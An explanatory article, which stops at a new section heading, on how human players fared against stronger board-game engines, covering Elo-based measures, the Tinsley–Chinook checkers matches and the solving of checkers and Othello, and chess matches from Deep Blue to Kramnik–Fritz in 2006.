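# Human players against AI in board games after the machines become stronger

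## How to measure the balance once a program is stronger

Computer programs overtook the best human players at checkers and chess in the 1990s and at Go in 2016 and 2017. People kept playing against them, and some still won with a head start, with another program's advice, or by steering the game into positions that the program handled badly. These programs, which players call engines, take a position in a board game and return a move.

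To judge how fast human success should disappear once engines are stronger, and what it would mean if it did not, one has to choose a starting date and know how a lead in strength affects results.

### The crossover

The crossover is the point from which the best program beats the best human in a serious match of even games, where neither side gets a head start. The advantage has to last, so one lost match doesn't establish it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ to 2½ in six games at standard tournament time limits. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the statistician Berg found that equally rated grandmasters draw roughly half of their games with each other. If two equally strong players draw half of their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match outright, so a result like that of 1997 would be unremarkable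 between them.

Too few games exist to settle the matter. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan estimates that the notable games between humans and machines under standard tournament conditions number in the low hundreds over some 40 years, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine.

Published dates for when chess programs overtook humans differ. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the 1997 match as the moment when programs became superhuman. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) argues that the match did not show Deep Blue to be the stronger player overall. It favors 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on a Swedish list of engine ratings and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts another program, Shredder 9, above the human level by 2005.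 The two later dates rest on ratings, so their reliability depends on what ratings can and can't measure.

### Ratings and expected scores

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the share of the points that each side will score. For the side that is *d* points weaker,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Players with equal ratings should score 50% each. A player 200 points behind should score 24%, a player 400 points behind 9%, and a player 800 points behind 1%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. After an event, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. The same formula gives a performance rating, which is the rating at which a player's results in one event would have been exactly as expected. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 gives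 it a performance rating about 58 points above its opponent's rating.

A player's score includes draws, so it differs from the chance of winning. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so a score of 24% could mean 24 wins in 100 games or 48 draws and no wins. Berg fitted an equation for the chance of a draw to about 2.1 million human games. Combined with the Elo formula, it predicts about 8 wins, 32 draws and 60 losses in 100 games for a player rated 2600 who has White against a player rated 2800. At a gap of 400 points (2400 against 2800), the figures are 2 wins, 14 draws and 84 losses, so wins become rare while draws still earn the weaker player some points.

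The formula is also inexact at large rating gaps. Berg found that in human games the weaker side does better than predicted. A player rated 2400 with White against Magnus Carlsen at 2872 should score 6% by the formula and 15% by Berg's corrected model, partly because White moves first, though Berg cautions that the model may be less accurate at such a large gap. Between engines, the stronger side scores more than the formula predicts. The evidence for humans against engines is thin. In *Computers vs computers and humans*, the chess statistician Sonas (2003) reported from research still in progress that the strongest programs scored below expectation against humans once they were more than 100 points ahead, but above it against players rated over 2600. It is therefore unclear whether the formula overestimates or underestimates a world champion's score against an engine.

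A more serious difficulty is that engines mostly play engines and humans mostly play humans. Ratings have meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced them. Adding 300 points to every engine on a list would not change any prediction about a game between two of those engines. Engines have to play humans to be placed on the human scale. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which keeps the list behind the 2006 date, set its scale with 337 tournament games against humans between 1987 and 1991, then carried it forward through games between engines. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, quotes the association's chairman as saying that by August 2000 the newest programs were plainly doing worse against people than the list implied, and that the association lowered every engine on it by 100 points. Rybka's margin over Kasparov six years later was 51 points.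 An error about half the size of that earlier correction would be enough to undo the 2006 crossover, or at least move it by a year or so.

### A baseline for declining human scores

Suppose nonetheless that human and machine are equally strong in some year and that the machine's lead then grows by 50 rating points a year. The human's expected score is 24% after 4 years, 9% after 8 and 1% after 16. A champion who played 100 games without a handicap against the best engine eight years after the crossover should still score about nine points. Some human wins after the crossover are therefore expected, but a score that stays well above this curve or stops falling would need a special explanation.

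The 50 points are an assumption, but one with some support. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from faster hardware. Later figures are similar. According to AI Impacts, the best engine on the Swedish list had reached 3558 by July 2020, while the highest rating any human had ever held was 2882. The lead had grown from 51 points to 676 in 14 years, or about 45 points a year.

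However, all of these figures come from games between engines. In the years before 2003, the top of the Swedish list was rising by about 70 points a year. If engines had improved at that rate against people, an evenly matched grandmaster's expected score would have fallen from 50% to 12% in five years. Yet Sonas found that players rated 2550 or more were doing as well against computers in 2003 as they had five years earlier. He explains that an engine that calculates 17 moves deep will easily beat one that calculates 15 deep, but the difference matters much less to a human, who looks nowhere near that far ahead. Human players had also got better at playing computers.

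The table gives the human's expected score under the 50-point assumption, under half that rate, and under the rate that Sonas found among engines.

| Years after parity | Lead grows by 25 a year | Lead grows by 50 a year | Lead grows by 70 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 24% | 17% |
| 8 | 24% | 9% | 4% |
| 12 | 15% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |

A human who scores 9% sixteen years after parity is doing either remarkably well or exactly as expected, depending on which column's assumption is used. The date chosen for parity matters as much. 1997 and 2006 are nine years apart, and under the middle assumption the human's expected score falls from 50% to 7% in nine years.

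### Engines and perfect play

A modern engine combines a search with an evaluation. The search follows lines of possible moves and replies, and the evaluation gives the position at the end of each line a number for how good it is for one side. The engine then works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best move, to find a value for every move it could play now. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so the lines multiply quickly. Regan describes how engines can skip lines that provably cannot affect the result, which cuts the effective number of moves per turn to about six, and how riskier shortcuts cut it to below two. Go engines usually extend the most promising lines one position at a time. The number of positions a Go engine examines before it moves (its visits, or playouts) is the usual measure of how much it searches, and any claim about its strength has to include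 this number. Grace estimates that, in the middle of the range, a Go program has about a 65% chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power.

In Deep Blue's day, people wrote the evaluation by hand, assigning values to features such as a rook or a safe king. Most current engines evaluate positions with a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Engines like DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both introduced in 2017, learn this formula by self-play. The engine plays many games against itself, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the network so that its evaluations better match how the games ended. The improved network then plays the next batch. This method needs no human games, but the network practices only on the sorts of positions that its own play produces. It can therefore have a blind spot, a class of positions that it systematically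 misjudges even though it is stronger than any human overall.

However strong it becomes, an engine of this kind relies on estimates, whereas perfect play always secures the best result obtainable against any opponent. In principle, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, and a game is solved once computation has established which of these its starting position is. Checkers has been solved as a draw, and nearly everyone who has studied the question expects the same result for chess, which remains unsolved. A 140-terabyte set of tables gives perfect play for every chess position of up to seven pieces. According to the mathematics site NRICH, perfect play in Go is known only on boards up to about 5×5, far smaller than the regulation 19×19.

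A human can struggle to beat perfect play even from a theoretically won position. In 1978 the programmer Ken Thompson gave his machine Belle a complete table for the ending of king and queen against king and rook, and challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win it with the queen within 50 moves. Browne failed at his first attempt, studied the ending, and captured the rook on move 50 of his second.

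If a game is a draw under perfect play, human scores against engines may stop falling before they reach zero. Regan makes this argument about engines, but it also applies to people. A player who can draw one game in ten against any opponent scores at least 5%, so no opponent, however strong, can earn a rating more than about 510 points higher from their games. Human scores in a game like checkers may therefore level off because the game is a draw, even if the engine has no weakness.

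### Measures for one-sided games

A human with an expected score of 1% will score about one point in a 100-game match. If the engine's lead grows from 800 to 1000 rating points, the human's expected total falls to 0.3 points, and nobody will play the thousands of games needed to detect the change. Games without a handicap are no longer informative at that stage, so one has to measure something else.

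One way is to give the human a head start and adjust it until that person scores 50% against a given program. This head start is called the break-even handicap. Go suits this method best. Even equal players need a correction, because Black moves first. The British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps* puts the value of the first move at about 7 points, and White receives about that many extra points, called komi, in the final score. Komi is often set at 7.5 to prevent draws. When the players are unequal, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, one for each grade of difference, which is meant to give both sides an even chance.

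Handicap stones are slightly less regular than they look. The Go writer antti (2020) points out in *Table* that a full move is worth twice komi. If 6.5 points make the game even and Black then passes, White must give Black 13 points to restore the balance. A traditional one-stone handicap, in which Black moves first and White gets no komi, is therefore worth half a stone, and a two-stone handicap one and a half. Using the Go engine KataGo, antti estimated the komi that would offset two stones at 21.5 points, three stones at 35 and nine at 122.5, with each added stone worth between 12.5 and 16.5 points. The larger values are uncertain because KataGo's evaluations of such lopsided positions were inconsistent. The scale is still much finer than in chess, where the stronger side plays without a piece and the step from a knight to a rook is large.

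Handicaps were used to measure the strength of Go programs long before the handicap match of 2026, but at first the program received the stones. In the Ing challenges, which ran until 2000, the year's best program played strong young players for prizes that rose as the handicap shrank. According to Grace's record of these games, the winning handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and then, in another stretch of three years, did not fall at all. Now that humans receive the stones, the same method can check the engine rating lists. If engines keep gaining hundreds of points against one another while the same professionals still break even at the same number of stones, most of those gains make no difference to play against humans.

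Another measure is to match a human–engine team, or centaur, against the same engine playing alone with the same hardware and time. The human on the team may consult engines before choosing each move. The team's score above 50% measures the value of the human's help, so a score of 53% would make it worth about 21 rating points. Frequent draws make this measure much less sensitive. Berg found that up to 84% of games between equally rated top engines end in draws. At that rate, a team that won all the remaining games would score only 58%, equivalent to 56 points. A result close to zero could mean that the human contributes nothing, or that the engine playing alone is already good enough to draw whatever the human contributes.

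A final measure is how often a person wins by deliberate exploitation, which means finding a fault in the engine and aiming for it. Elo ratings don't capture this, because they predict the same score against two opponents of equal rating, even if one has spent months studying the engine and the other has never played it. The Swedish association threw out some of its older calibration games because it believed that people had since learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses. It is useful to compare the share of games a person wins with the prepared method against a fixed version of the engine with the same person's share in ordinary play. An engine can be rated 800 points above somebody and still lose most of the games in which that person uses the method. How much such a result shows depends on the number of visits the engine had, whether the person needed a computer to find the fault, and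 whether the method still works after the developers have trained the engine against it.

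## Checkers and Othello: from close matches to perfect play

In checkers, unlike most board games, it is possible to tell how far the best humans fall short of perfect play. A world champion and a program played close matches in the early 1990s, and in 2007 computer scientists determined the result of perfect play.

Each side in checkers starts with 12 pieces on an 8×8 board. Pieces move one square diagonally forward and capture by jumping, and a player who can capture must do so. A piece that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backward. A player wins by capturing all the opposing pieces or leaving them without a legal move.

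Claims that computers had conquered checkers came thirty years too early. In 1962 a program by Arthur Samuel beat Robert Nealy, a player from Connecticut, in a single game, and the press concluded that checkers was solved. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) reports that Nealy won a match against the program a year later without losing a game. In 1965 the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then playing for the world title.

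### Tinsley and Chinook

Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor in Florida, dominated checkers from 1950 until his death in 1995. He lost seven games in those 45 years, according to *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996), out of thousands that included exhibitions and casual play. The last two losses were to Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began building in 1989. That count implies five losses before 1992, but *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) gives three for 1950 to 1991.

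Tinsley won a 14-game match against Chinook in 1990 with one win and 13 draws. Chinook had by then qualified to challenge him for the world title, but the governing bodies refused to let a machine play for it. Tinsley resigned his title in protest and agreed to play Chinook anyway, and the governing bodies created a separate man–machine championship for the match.

Tinsley and Chinook played in London in August 1992. Tinsley won by four games to two, with 33 draws, but one of his wins came from a computer fault. He had slept badly and was exhausted in the first week, and Chinook was leading by two wins to one when it froze in game 18. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) reports that the program stopped 27 minutes into the first hour, in which each player had to make 20 moves, and that its team had to resign. Tinsley then won games 25 and 39. Excluding the frozen game, he won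 by three games to two over 38 games. That is a score of 51%, equivalent to a lead of about 9 rating points, which is far too small for 38 games to establish who was stronger.

The rematch began in Boston on August 15, 1994. The first six games were draws, although Chinook came close to winning the second. Tinsley then fell ill and resigned the match and the title on August 18. Doctors diagnosed cancer a week later, and he died the following April. Schaeffer (2019), who had spent most of two years preparing for the rematch, remembered the victory as bittersweet.

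Don Lafferty, who had tied with Tinsley and Chinook for first place in that year's U.S. Championship, took over as challenger. The University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* gives the result of his 20-game match against Chinook as one win each and 18 draws. Chinook therefore kept its title, and did so again in a second match against Lafferty.

On this evidence, Chinook outlasted Tinsley rather than beating him. Six draws hardly count against him, because two players who draw 33 games out of 38 will draw six in a row about 43% of the time. Chinook also failed to beat Lafferty in Boston. The case that it had overtaken all humans rests on later results. Schaeffer and Lake report a single loss in its last 242 games against the strongest players, more than 220 of them against grandmasters, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe it as much stronger than any human by 1996.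 These are its developers' judgments, and a low number of losses is weaker evidence than it seems, since Tinsley hardly ever lost either. If overtaking humans requires beating the best human in a completed match, Chinook never did so while Tinsley was alive.

### Solving the game from both ends

A proof that a program never loses would show, without a match, that no human could beat it. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so Schaeffer's group worked forward from the start of the game and backward from its end.

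The group built databases backwards from the end of the game. A side with the only piece on the board has won. The computer then lists every position with two pieces. A position is a win if some move leads to a position the opponent loses, and a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. The computer repeats this check until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. The same procedure works for three pieces, because every capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose value the computer already has. The group reached ten pieces in 2005, with exact values for 39 trillion positions. Faster hardware made the later stages feasible. The databases for up to eight pieces, finished in 1996, had taken seven years to compute, but recomputing them in 2001 took only a month.

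Another program built a tree of moves and replies from the beginning of the game and chose which positions to examine next. It started with a line that human players considered best, to reach relevant positions quickly. It sent positions to other computers, about 50 on average in the final year. For each position, Chinook first searched for about 15 seconds. If it found no proven result, a second program spent about 100 seconds trying to prove one.

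The group used Chinook's estimates to guide this work, but the finished proof could not rely on them. At first, they treated any position with a high or low enough estimate as won or lost, and completed a provisional proof on that assumption. They then raised the threshold and filled in the missing parts of the proof, and repeated this until only proven wins and losses counted.

The two searches met because captures are compulsory and pieces disappear quickly. Once a line of play was down to ten pieces, the database supplied its exact value, which the program could carry back towards the opening. The program could skip many positions because proving that Black can hold a draw requires only one adequate Black move in each position, although the proof has to cover every White reply.

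Black has seven possible opening moves. The group proved that after one of them, written 9–13, White can force a draw but not a win, so Black can draw. For each of the other six, the group found a White reply that secures at least a draw, so Black cannot force a win with any opening move. The proof required solving only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game.

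Checkers is a draw with perfect play. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the game as weakly solved, meaning that they know the result from the starting position and have a strategy that achieves it against any opponent. A strong solution would give the value of every position that could arise. Because the solution is weak, the proof may not contain the winning reply to an opponent's mistake. The group checked its calculations for consistency, and others independently verified some of them.

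### What the solution shows about the best human play

Grandmasters had correctly expected a draw for decades, but this alone does not show that they played well enough to reach one.

A player who loses from a drawn starting position must have made at least one losing mistake. In tournaments, however, players draw lots for the first three moves, and the 2007 result does not mean that every such opening is a draw. One of the 19 openings in the proof is a loss for Black. If the openings in Tinsley's seven losses were all draws, he made at least one losing mistake in each game and did not recover the draw. One of these losses was the eighth game in London, where The Spectator (1992) identifies his tenth move as weak and notes that Chinook's evaluation of its own chances then rose with every move.

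However, the number of losses is only a minimum count of losing mistakes, because a player can make one and still draw or win if the opponent fails to exploit it. Finding such mistakes requires checking the games move by move, and the available checks cover only single games.

In the tenth game of the 1990 match, Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move on the board and Tinsley told him at once that he would regret it. Chinook was searching 20 moves ahead and evaluated the position as being in its favor. It resigned on move 36, and Tinsley later wrote that he had seen the win by move 11. Schaeffer and Lake afterwards used the larger databases to prove that the tenth move loses and that an alternative would have drawn. Schaeffer estimates that Chinook would have needed to search 60 moves ahead to find this during the game.

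Tinsley's first win in a title match against Hellman, after 24 draws, came from a mistake Hellman made several moves later than commentators had thought. The Checker Maven's *The Legendary Tinsley* at first agreed with the commentators, using analysis by the engine KingsRow. Ed Gilbert then examined the position after the supposed losing move with KingsRow and a ten-piece database, and found that it was still a draw. Tinsley's play in that stretch never gave up the draw, but he was not yet winning when commentators thought he was.

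Human players had the main result right, but published opening theory contained many errors of detail. Chinook's library held 60,000 opening positions, mostly from the checkers literature, and checking them by computer produced hundreds of corrections and refuted some major lines. Still, a few hundred errors in that much analysis suggest that expert play was close to perfect in the positions experts had studied most.

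### How a draw protects the weaker player

In a drawn position, a player can choose an inferior move, and then another, without any effect on the result. Only a mistake that turns a draw into a loss costs anything. Suppose a perfect program plays a human who makes such a mistake in a fraction *p* of games. The human loses those games and draws the rest, so

expected score = (1 − *p*) / 2.

Tinsley lost 2 of the 38 games in London that did not end in a computer failure. If he had made losing mistakes at the same rate against a perfect opponent, he would have scored 47%, which is 18 rating points behind perfect play. A player who made a losing mistake in half of all games would score 25%, or 191 points behind. A program that started level with that player and gained 50 points a year would reach perfect play within four years and could not improve further.

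The calculation somewhat overstates Tinsley's strength, because a perfect opponent would also punish the mistakes that Chinook missed. The value of *p* may also vary, since some draws are much harder to hold than others. Schaeffer and Lake gave Chinook a way to rank drawn positions by how difficult they were for the opponent, and Chinook won several games that should have been draws.

In nine men's morris, a more extreme case, perfect play also leads to a draw, but the weaker side keeps the draw only if it can find the right moves. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that aims for draws that leave its opponent little room for error. Once the program reached a position from which perfect play led to a drawn ending with six pieces against three, its opponent almost always made a mistake before reaching that ending.

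### Othello

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc has to trap a line of opposing discs, which then change color, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Like checkers, Othello is a draw under perfect play. Takeshi Murakami, then the world champion, lost to Michael Buro's program Logistello in Princeton in August 1997.

Logistello won all six games. Each side had two hours per game, and the program ran on a single 233-MHz Pentium Pro, an ordinary processor of the time (Althoefer, 1997, *Othello man machine match*). The first three scores were 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26. Murakami (2000) writes in *Othello* that he lost the fourth game 55–9 and that his closest loss was 37–27. Days earlier, Logistello had also beaten Tetsuya Nakajima, who had just won Japan's Meijin title, 2–0 in games with 30 minutes a side, according to the University of Alberta's *Tetsuya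 Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997).

Six losses in a row are not conclusive alone, because a player with a 30% chance of winning each game would lose all six about 12% of the time. But Murakami lost every game by at least ten discs, had studied Logistello's earlier games, and thought he would have lost even if he had been ten times stronger.

The first match between them was one-sided, but the machines may have become stronger years earlier. Murakami recalls a 1993 article in which the computer scientist Hans Berliner claimed that human Othello players were refusing all challenges from computers. Murakami objected and offered to play, but the match fell through for lack of sponsors. The machines had therefore overtaken human players by 1997 at the latest. Othello may have had an earlier period when matches would have been close, as they were in checkers, but none were played.

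Murakami attributes the difference to how much the board changes with each move. A single move can flip up to 18 discs, which makes future positions hard to visualize. He looked 10 to 15 moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. Logistello searched every line 14 moves ahead and promising lines 22 moves ahead. With 24 squares left, it could calculate the rest of the game exactly within about six minutes. Murakami had rarely seen two humans play that last stretch, 12 moves each, perfectly.

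*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that the game is a draw with perfect play, as human experts had predicted. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, far more than checkers, but the board fills up after at most 60 moves, so a search can reach the end of the game without a database built backwards from final positions. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares in which the player to move has a legal move, and used Edax, a strong engine, to estimate the value of each. He then selected 2,587 of these positions that would together prove a draw if their estimated values were correct.

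He then tested the predictions by searching down to positions with 36 empty squares, which a modified version of Edax could solve exactly. Whenever a result differed from its estimate, his program identified the additional positions the proof required. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions in total, and all 2,587 predictions were correct.

Takizawa calls this a weak solution that only just meets the definition. His program stores results until 36 squares are empty and then relies on Edax to calculate the rest, which can take a long time. It never loses, but it may fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. He says he cannot entirely rule out hardware faults, although most of the calculations ran on machines with error-correcting memory. He has published the code and raw results so that others can repeat the work.

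A draw gives Othello players little protection because, on a full board, it requires a score of exactly 32–32, and a single disc's difference decides the game. Murakami gives an example from the 1996 World Championship. David Shaman, the 1993 champion, had five empty squares left and four possible moves, of which one won, two drew and one lost. He thought for several minutes and chose a drawing move. Murakami says that most experienced players, himself included, would also have missed the win.

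## Chess on equal terms since 1997

Nobody has solved chess, so the evidence that engines have overtaken the best humans has to come from games. Serious games on equal terms were always rare and stopped within ten years of Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Deep Blue was a one-off machine with 480 chips used only to search and evaluate chess positions. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that it examined 126 million positions a second on average during the match. In three minutes it could follow every line about 12 half-moves deep (single moves by one side), and forcing lines further. Its evaluation recognized about 8,000 features of a position, most of which the team had weighted by hand. For example, a rook normally earns a bonus for standing on a column with no pawns in its way. Deep Blue gave the rook about half that bonus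 if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn and so clear the column. The team considers this feature critical to the second game of the match.

Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth. He resigned the second game in a position that other players soon found he could have drawn by repeatedly giving check. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. In the sixth game he probably played two familiar opening moves in the wrong order, and he resigned after 19 moves.

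Shortly after the 1997 match, Schaeffer and Plaat concluded in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that Deep Blue was not yet better than the best human. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, including at least one missed win in the fourth game. They also pointed out that Deep Blue had not shown it could beat any other top grandmaster. In 1996, a slower version had lost to Kasparov 4–2. Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* quotes Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's designers, as saying after that loss that the same machine might win next time because there was always an element of chance.

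A rematch could have settled the question. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team recalls in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that before the last game he expected a drawn match and probably a rematch. Kasparov asked for ten games over 20 days, and for the records of ten games that Deep Blue had played against somebody else. IBM declined because it had achieved its goal, and the complete machine never played a match against anyone but Kasparov.

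Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's world title in 2000, later compared Deep Blue's moves with those of Fritz, a commercial program running on his laptop, and describes the results in his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018). Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when deep calculation was required, and usually a slightly better one when the position called for positional judgment. Kramnik is convinced that Kasparov was still much the stronger player in 1997. This is one player's judgment, but it makes his own match against Fritz in 2002 relevant to the 1997 match as well.

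### The matches of 2002 to 2006

The table lists the main even-game matches after Deep Blue. They used tournament time limits, typically 40 moves in two hours for each side.

| Date and place | Players | Conditions | Human wins, draws, losses | Score (humans first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2002, Manama | Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 8 games; Kramnik had the program in advance | 2, 4, 2 | 4–4 |
| Jan.–Feb. 2003, New York | Kasparov – Deep Junior | 6 games | 1, 4, 1 | 3–3 |
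| Nov. 2003, New York | Kasparov – X3D Fritz | 4 games on a virtual board | 1, 2, 1 | 2–2 |
| Oct. 2004, Bilbao | Topalov, Ponomariov, Karjakin – Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 12 games; each program on different hardware | 1, 5, 6 | 3½–8½ |
| June 2005, London | Adams – Hydra | 6 games; Hydra on special hardware | 0, 1, 5 | ½–5½ |
| Nov. 2005, Bilbao | Ponomariov, Kasimdzhanov, Khalifman – Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 12 games | 1, 6, 5 | 4–8 |
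| Nov.–Dec. 2006, Bonn | Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 6 games | 0, 4, 2 | 2–4 |

The conditions in Manama favored Kramnik. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kramnik versus Deep Fritz*, the makers of Fritz had to freeze the program months before the match and give him that version to practice against, though they could still adjust its choice of openings. Fritz searched about 3.5 million positions a second on an eight-processor computer, less than 3% of Deep Blue's average speed.

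Kramnik scored three points in the first four games against Fritz and one in the last four. ChessBase's *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match! Final Score* (2002) attributes his early wins to simplified positions. The Fritz team then chose openings that kept the queens on the board, which made calculation more important, and Kramnik lost the next two games. He blundered in one and resigned the other in a position he could have defended.

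Similar errors affected the result of Kasparov's match with Deep Junior. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) reports that he won the first game in 27 moves but lost the third after taking risks when short of time and missing a certain draw. He agreed to a draw in the last game in a position he considered at least equal. In FIDE's *Garry Kasparov Post Match Press Conference*, he explains that he would have played on against any human, but that the risk of a blunder grows as a game goes on.

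In 2002 and 2003 the two champions won 4 games, lost 4 and drew 10. Between 2004 and 2006 the human players won 2, lost 18 and drew 16, scoring 10 points out of 36, or 28%. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) dates the change to the first Bilbao event, but the best human did not play the best program there. The only human win, according to ChessBase's *Feeding frenzy in Bilbao*, was by Sergey Karjakin, who was 14.

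The Bonn match comes closest to meeting the definition of the crossover, since Kramnik was the reigning world champion. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) gives the result as 4–2 to the computer. This alone is weak evidence that the computer was stronger, because if two equal players draw half of their games, a particular one of them will win a six-game match by at least that margin 19% of the time. Kramnik also lost one of his two lost games by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Hydra's 5½–½ win over Michael Adams is far stronger evidence, since an equal opponent would do that well only about 0.3% of the time, but Adams was a top-ten player and not the champion. The two results together make it likely that the best engines had passed the best humans by 2006, as the rating lists also suggest.

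### How humans beat stronger calculators

The engines of this period still relied on hand-written evaluations. They missed a move's main consequence if it lay beyond the end of the search and no feature of the evaluation accounted for it. Players call the limit of the search the search horizon, and anti-computer play consisted largely of steering the game so that the important events lay beyond it.

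Closed positions were the standard way to do this. When the pawns block each other, there are few captures to calculate, and the pieces need many moves to get around the pawns and reach useful squares. Mueller (2002), in *(1) Deep Fritz (2741)*, expected Kramnik to aim for such positions in Manama. Kramnik got one in the seventh game, in which nobody exchanged a pawn. The Chess Drum quotes Fritz's programmer, Frans Morsch, as calling such positions "our worst fear." Kramnik had just lost twice, and he offered a draw rather than take the risks needed to win.

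Engines also misjudged permanent features of a position. Müller and Schaeffer cite a 1993 game between the program Hitech and David Bronstein, a former challenger for the world title. Material was roughly equal, but one of Hitech's rooks was trapped, and Bronstein won.

A player with less material can exploit the same weakness to save a game by building a fortress, an arrangement of pieces and pawns that the opponent cannot break through. An engine that counts material will keep scoring the position in the attacker's favor, although the attacker cannot win. The chess programmer Omid David blamed the draw in the first game in Manama on Fritz's inability to detect this kind of blockade.

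Engines played their first moves from a stored library of openings, so a human could make an unusual early move to force the program to rely on its own evaluation. This was risky because it also took the human out of familiar positions. In 1997 Kasparov chose openings he rarely played, and Schaeffer and Plaat list this among the reasons he lost. Kasparov wrote afterwards that his anti-computer strategy had worked perfectly in the first game but never again.

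### Kasparov against X3D Fritz, game three

Kasparov's win on November 16, 2003 shows how a player could use a closed position to beat an engine. He had White and was a point behind in the match. Chess players letter the columns a to h from White's left and number the rows 1 to 8 from White's side.

By White's twelfth move the left half of the board had locked. White's pawns on b6, c5, d4 and e3 stood directly in front of Black's pawns on b7, c6, d5 and e4, so none of the eight could advance. Mueller (2003), in *(1) Kasparov,G (2830)*, criticizes Fritz's pawn moves to a5 on move 7 and e4 on move 10, the second of which closed the center. The pawn on a5 was now weak, and Black's only useful plan was to advance the f- and g-pawns on the other side of the board.

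On move 14, Fritz put a bishop on d6, where one of White's pawns could take it. Taking it would have cost Kasparov his queen, so he protected his b6 pawn with a rook instead. Fritz moved the bishop back to e7, and Kasparov took the a5 pawn with a knight on move 16. The Washington Times (2003) says the bishop's retreat was not a bad move in itself but showed that Fritz had no plan. Black's only hope was to attack with the kingside pawns, but Fritz could not search far enough ahead to find that attack.

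Between moves 23 and 33, Kasparov walked his king from e1 to a1, where it was safe behind his own pawns. From move 27 he pushed his a-pawn to a4, a5 and a6. Fritz captured it with the b7 pawn, which left White's b6 pawn two steps from becoming a queen, with no enemy pawn in its way. Mueller recommends advancing Black's f-pawn at several points, but Fritz never did so and instead moved its king to h8, back to g8 and to h8 again.

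Fritz's operators resigned on move 45, when White was about to bring both rooks to the a-file and break through. According to ChessBase, Fritz's evaluation at that point was only about a pawn and a half in White's favor, so even after 30 moves of this it did not reflect that the position was lost.

Such positions did not guarantee a win. Kasparov also got the closed, maneuvering position he wanted in the previous game, according to ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout*, but he blundered and lost. Slow plans give the human many chances to blunder. A player with a 1% chance of blundering on each move gets through 40 moves without a blunder only about two times in three.

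### The last human win

Chess writers often describe Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz in Bilbao on November 21, 2005, as the last human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions. The arbiter, David Levy, recorded the game in detail.

Fritz gave up a pawn on move 6 to develop its pieces faster, which was a poor trade in that type of position. Levy (2005) reports in *Bilbao* that Ponomariov was steadily consolidating his advantage when he pushed his g-pawn two squares on move 31. He had forgotten that a black pawn could capture it *en passant*, a special capture allowed after a two-square pawn move. His position collapsed, and he wanted to resign.

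On move 39 Fritz could have won by exchanging queens and advancing its f-pawn, but it played a bishop to c2 instead. Its operator resigned 17 half-moves later, though Fritz, playing Black, still had a bishop and a knight against a rook and would have been ahead on a simple count of the pieces. Levy says that Fritz could not have searched deeply enough to see that the bishop move lost. The notes to the game mark a capture two moves later as another mistake, so the bishop move may not have been the only cause of the loss.

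The claim holds for the major matches. The humans managed only one draw in the next round (Levy, 2005, *Wham! 2½-½ for the machines in Bilbao*), and all three games of the last round were draws (ChessBase, 2005, *8:4 final score for the machines*). Kramnik did not win a game in Bonn. A later win in some minor event is harder to rule out. Humans still won occasional fast games. Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading engine, in an online blitz game in 2008 by keeping the position closed.

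But the date of Ponomariov's win is weak evidence of when humans lost the ability to win. Only 12 games in the table followed it, six in Bilbao and six in Bonn. Humans won 2 of the 36 games from 2004 to 2006, and at that rate a run of 12 games without a human win would happen about half the time. Kramnik thinks a human could still beat a top program in 2006 but no longer could by around 2010.

### Why the chances disappeared

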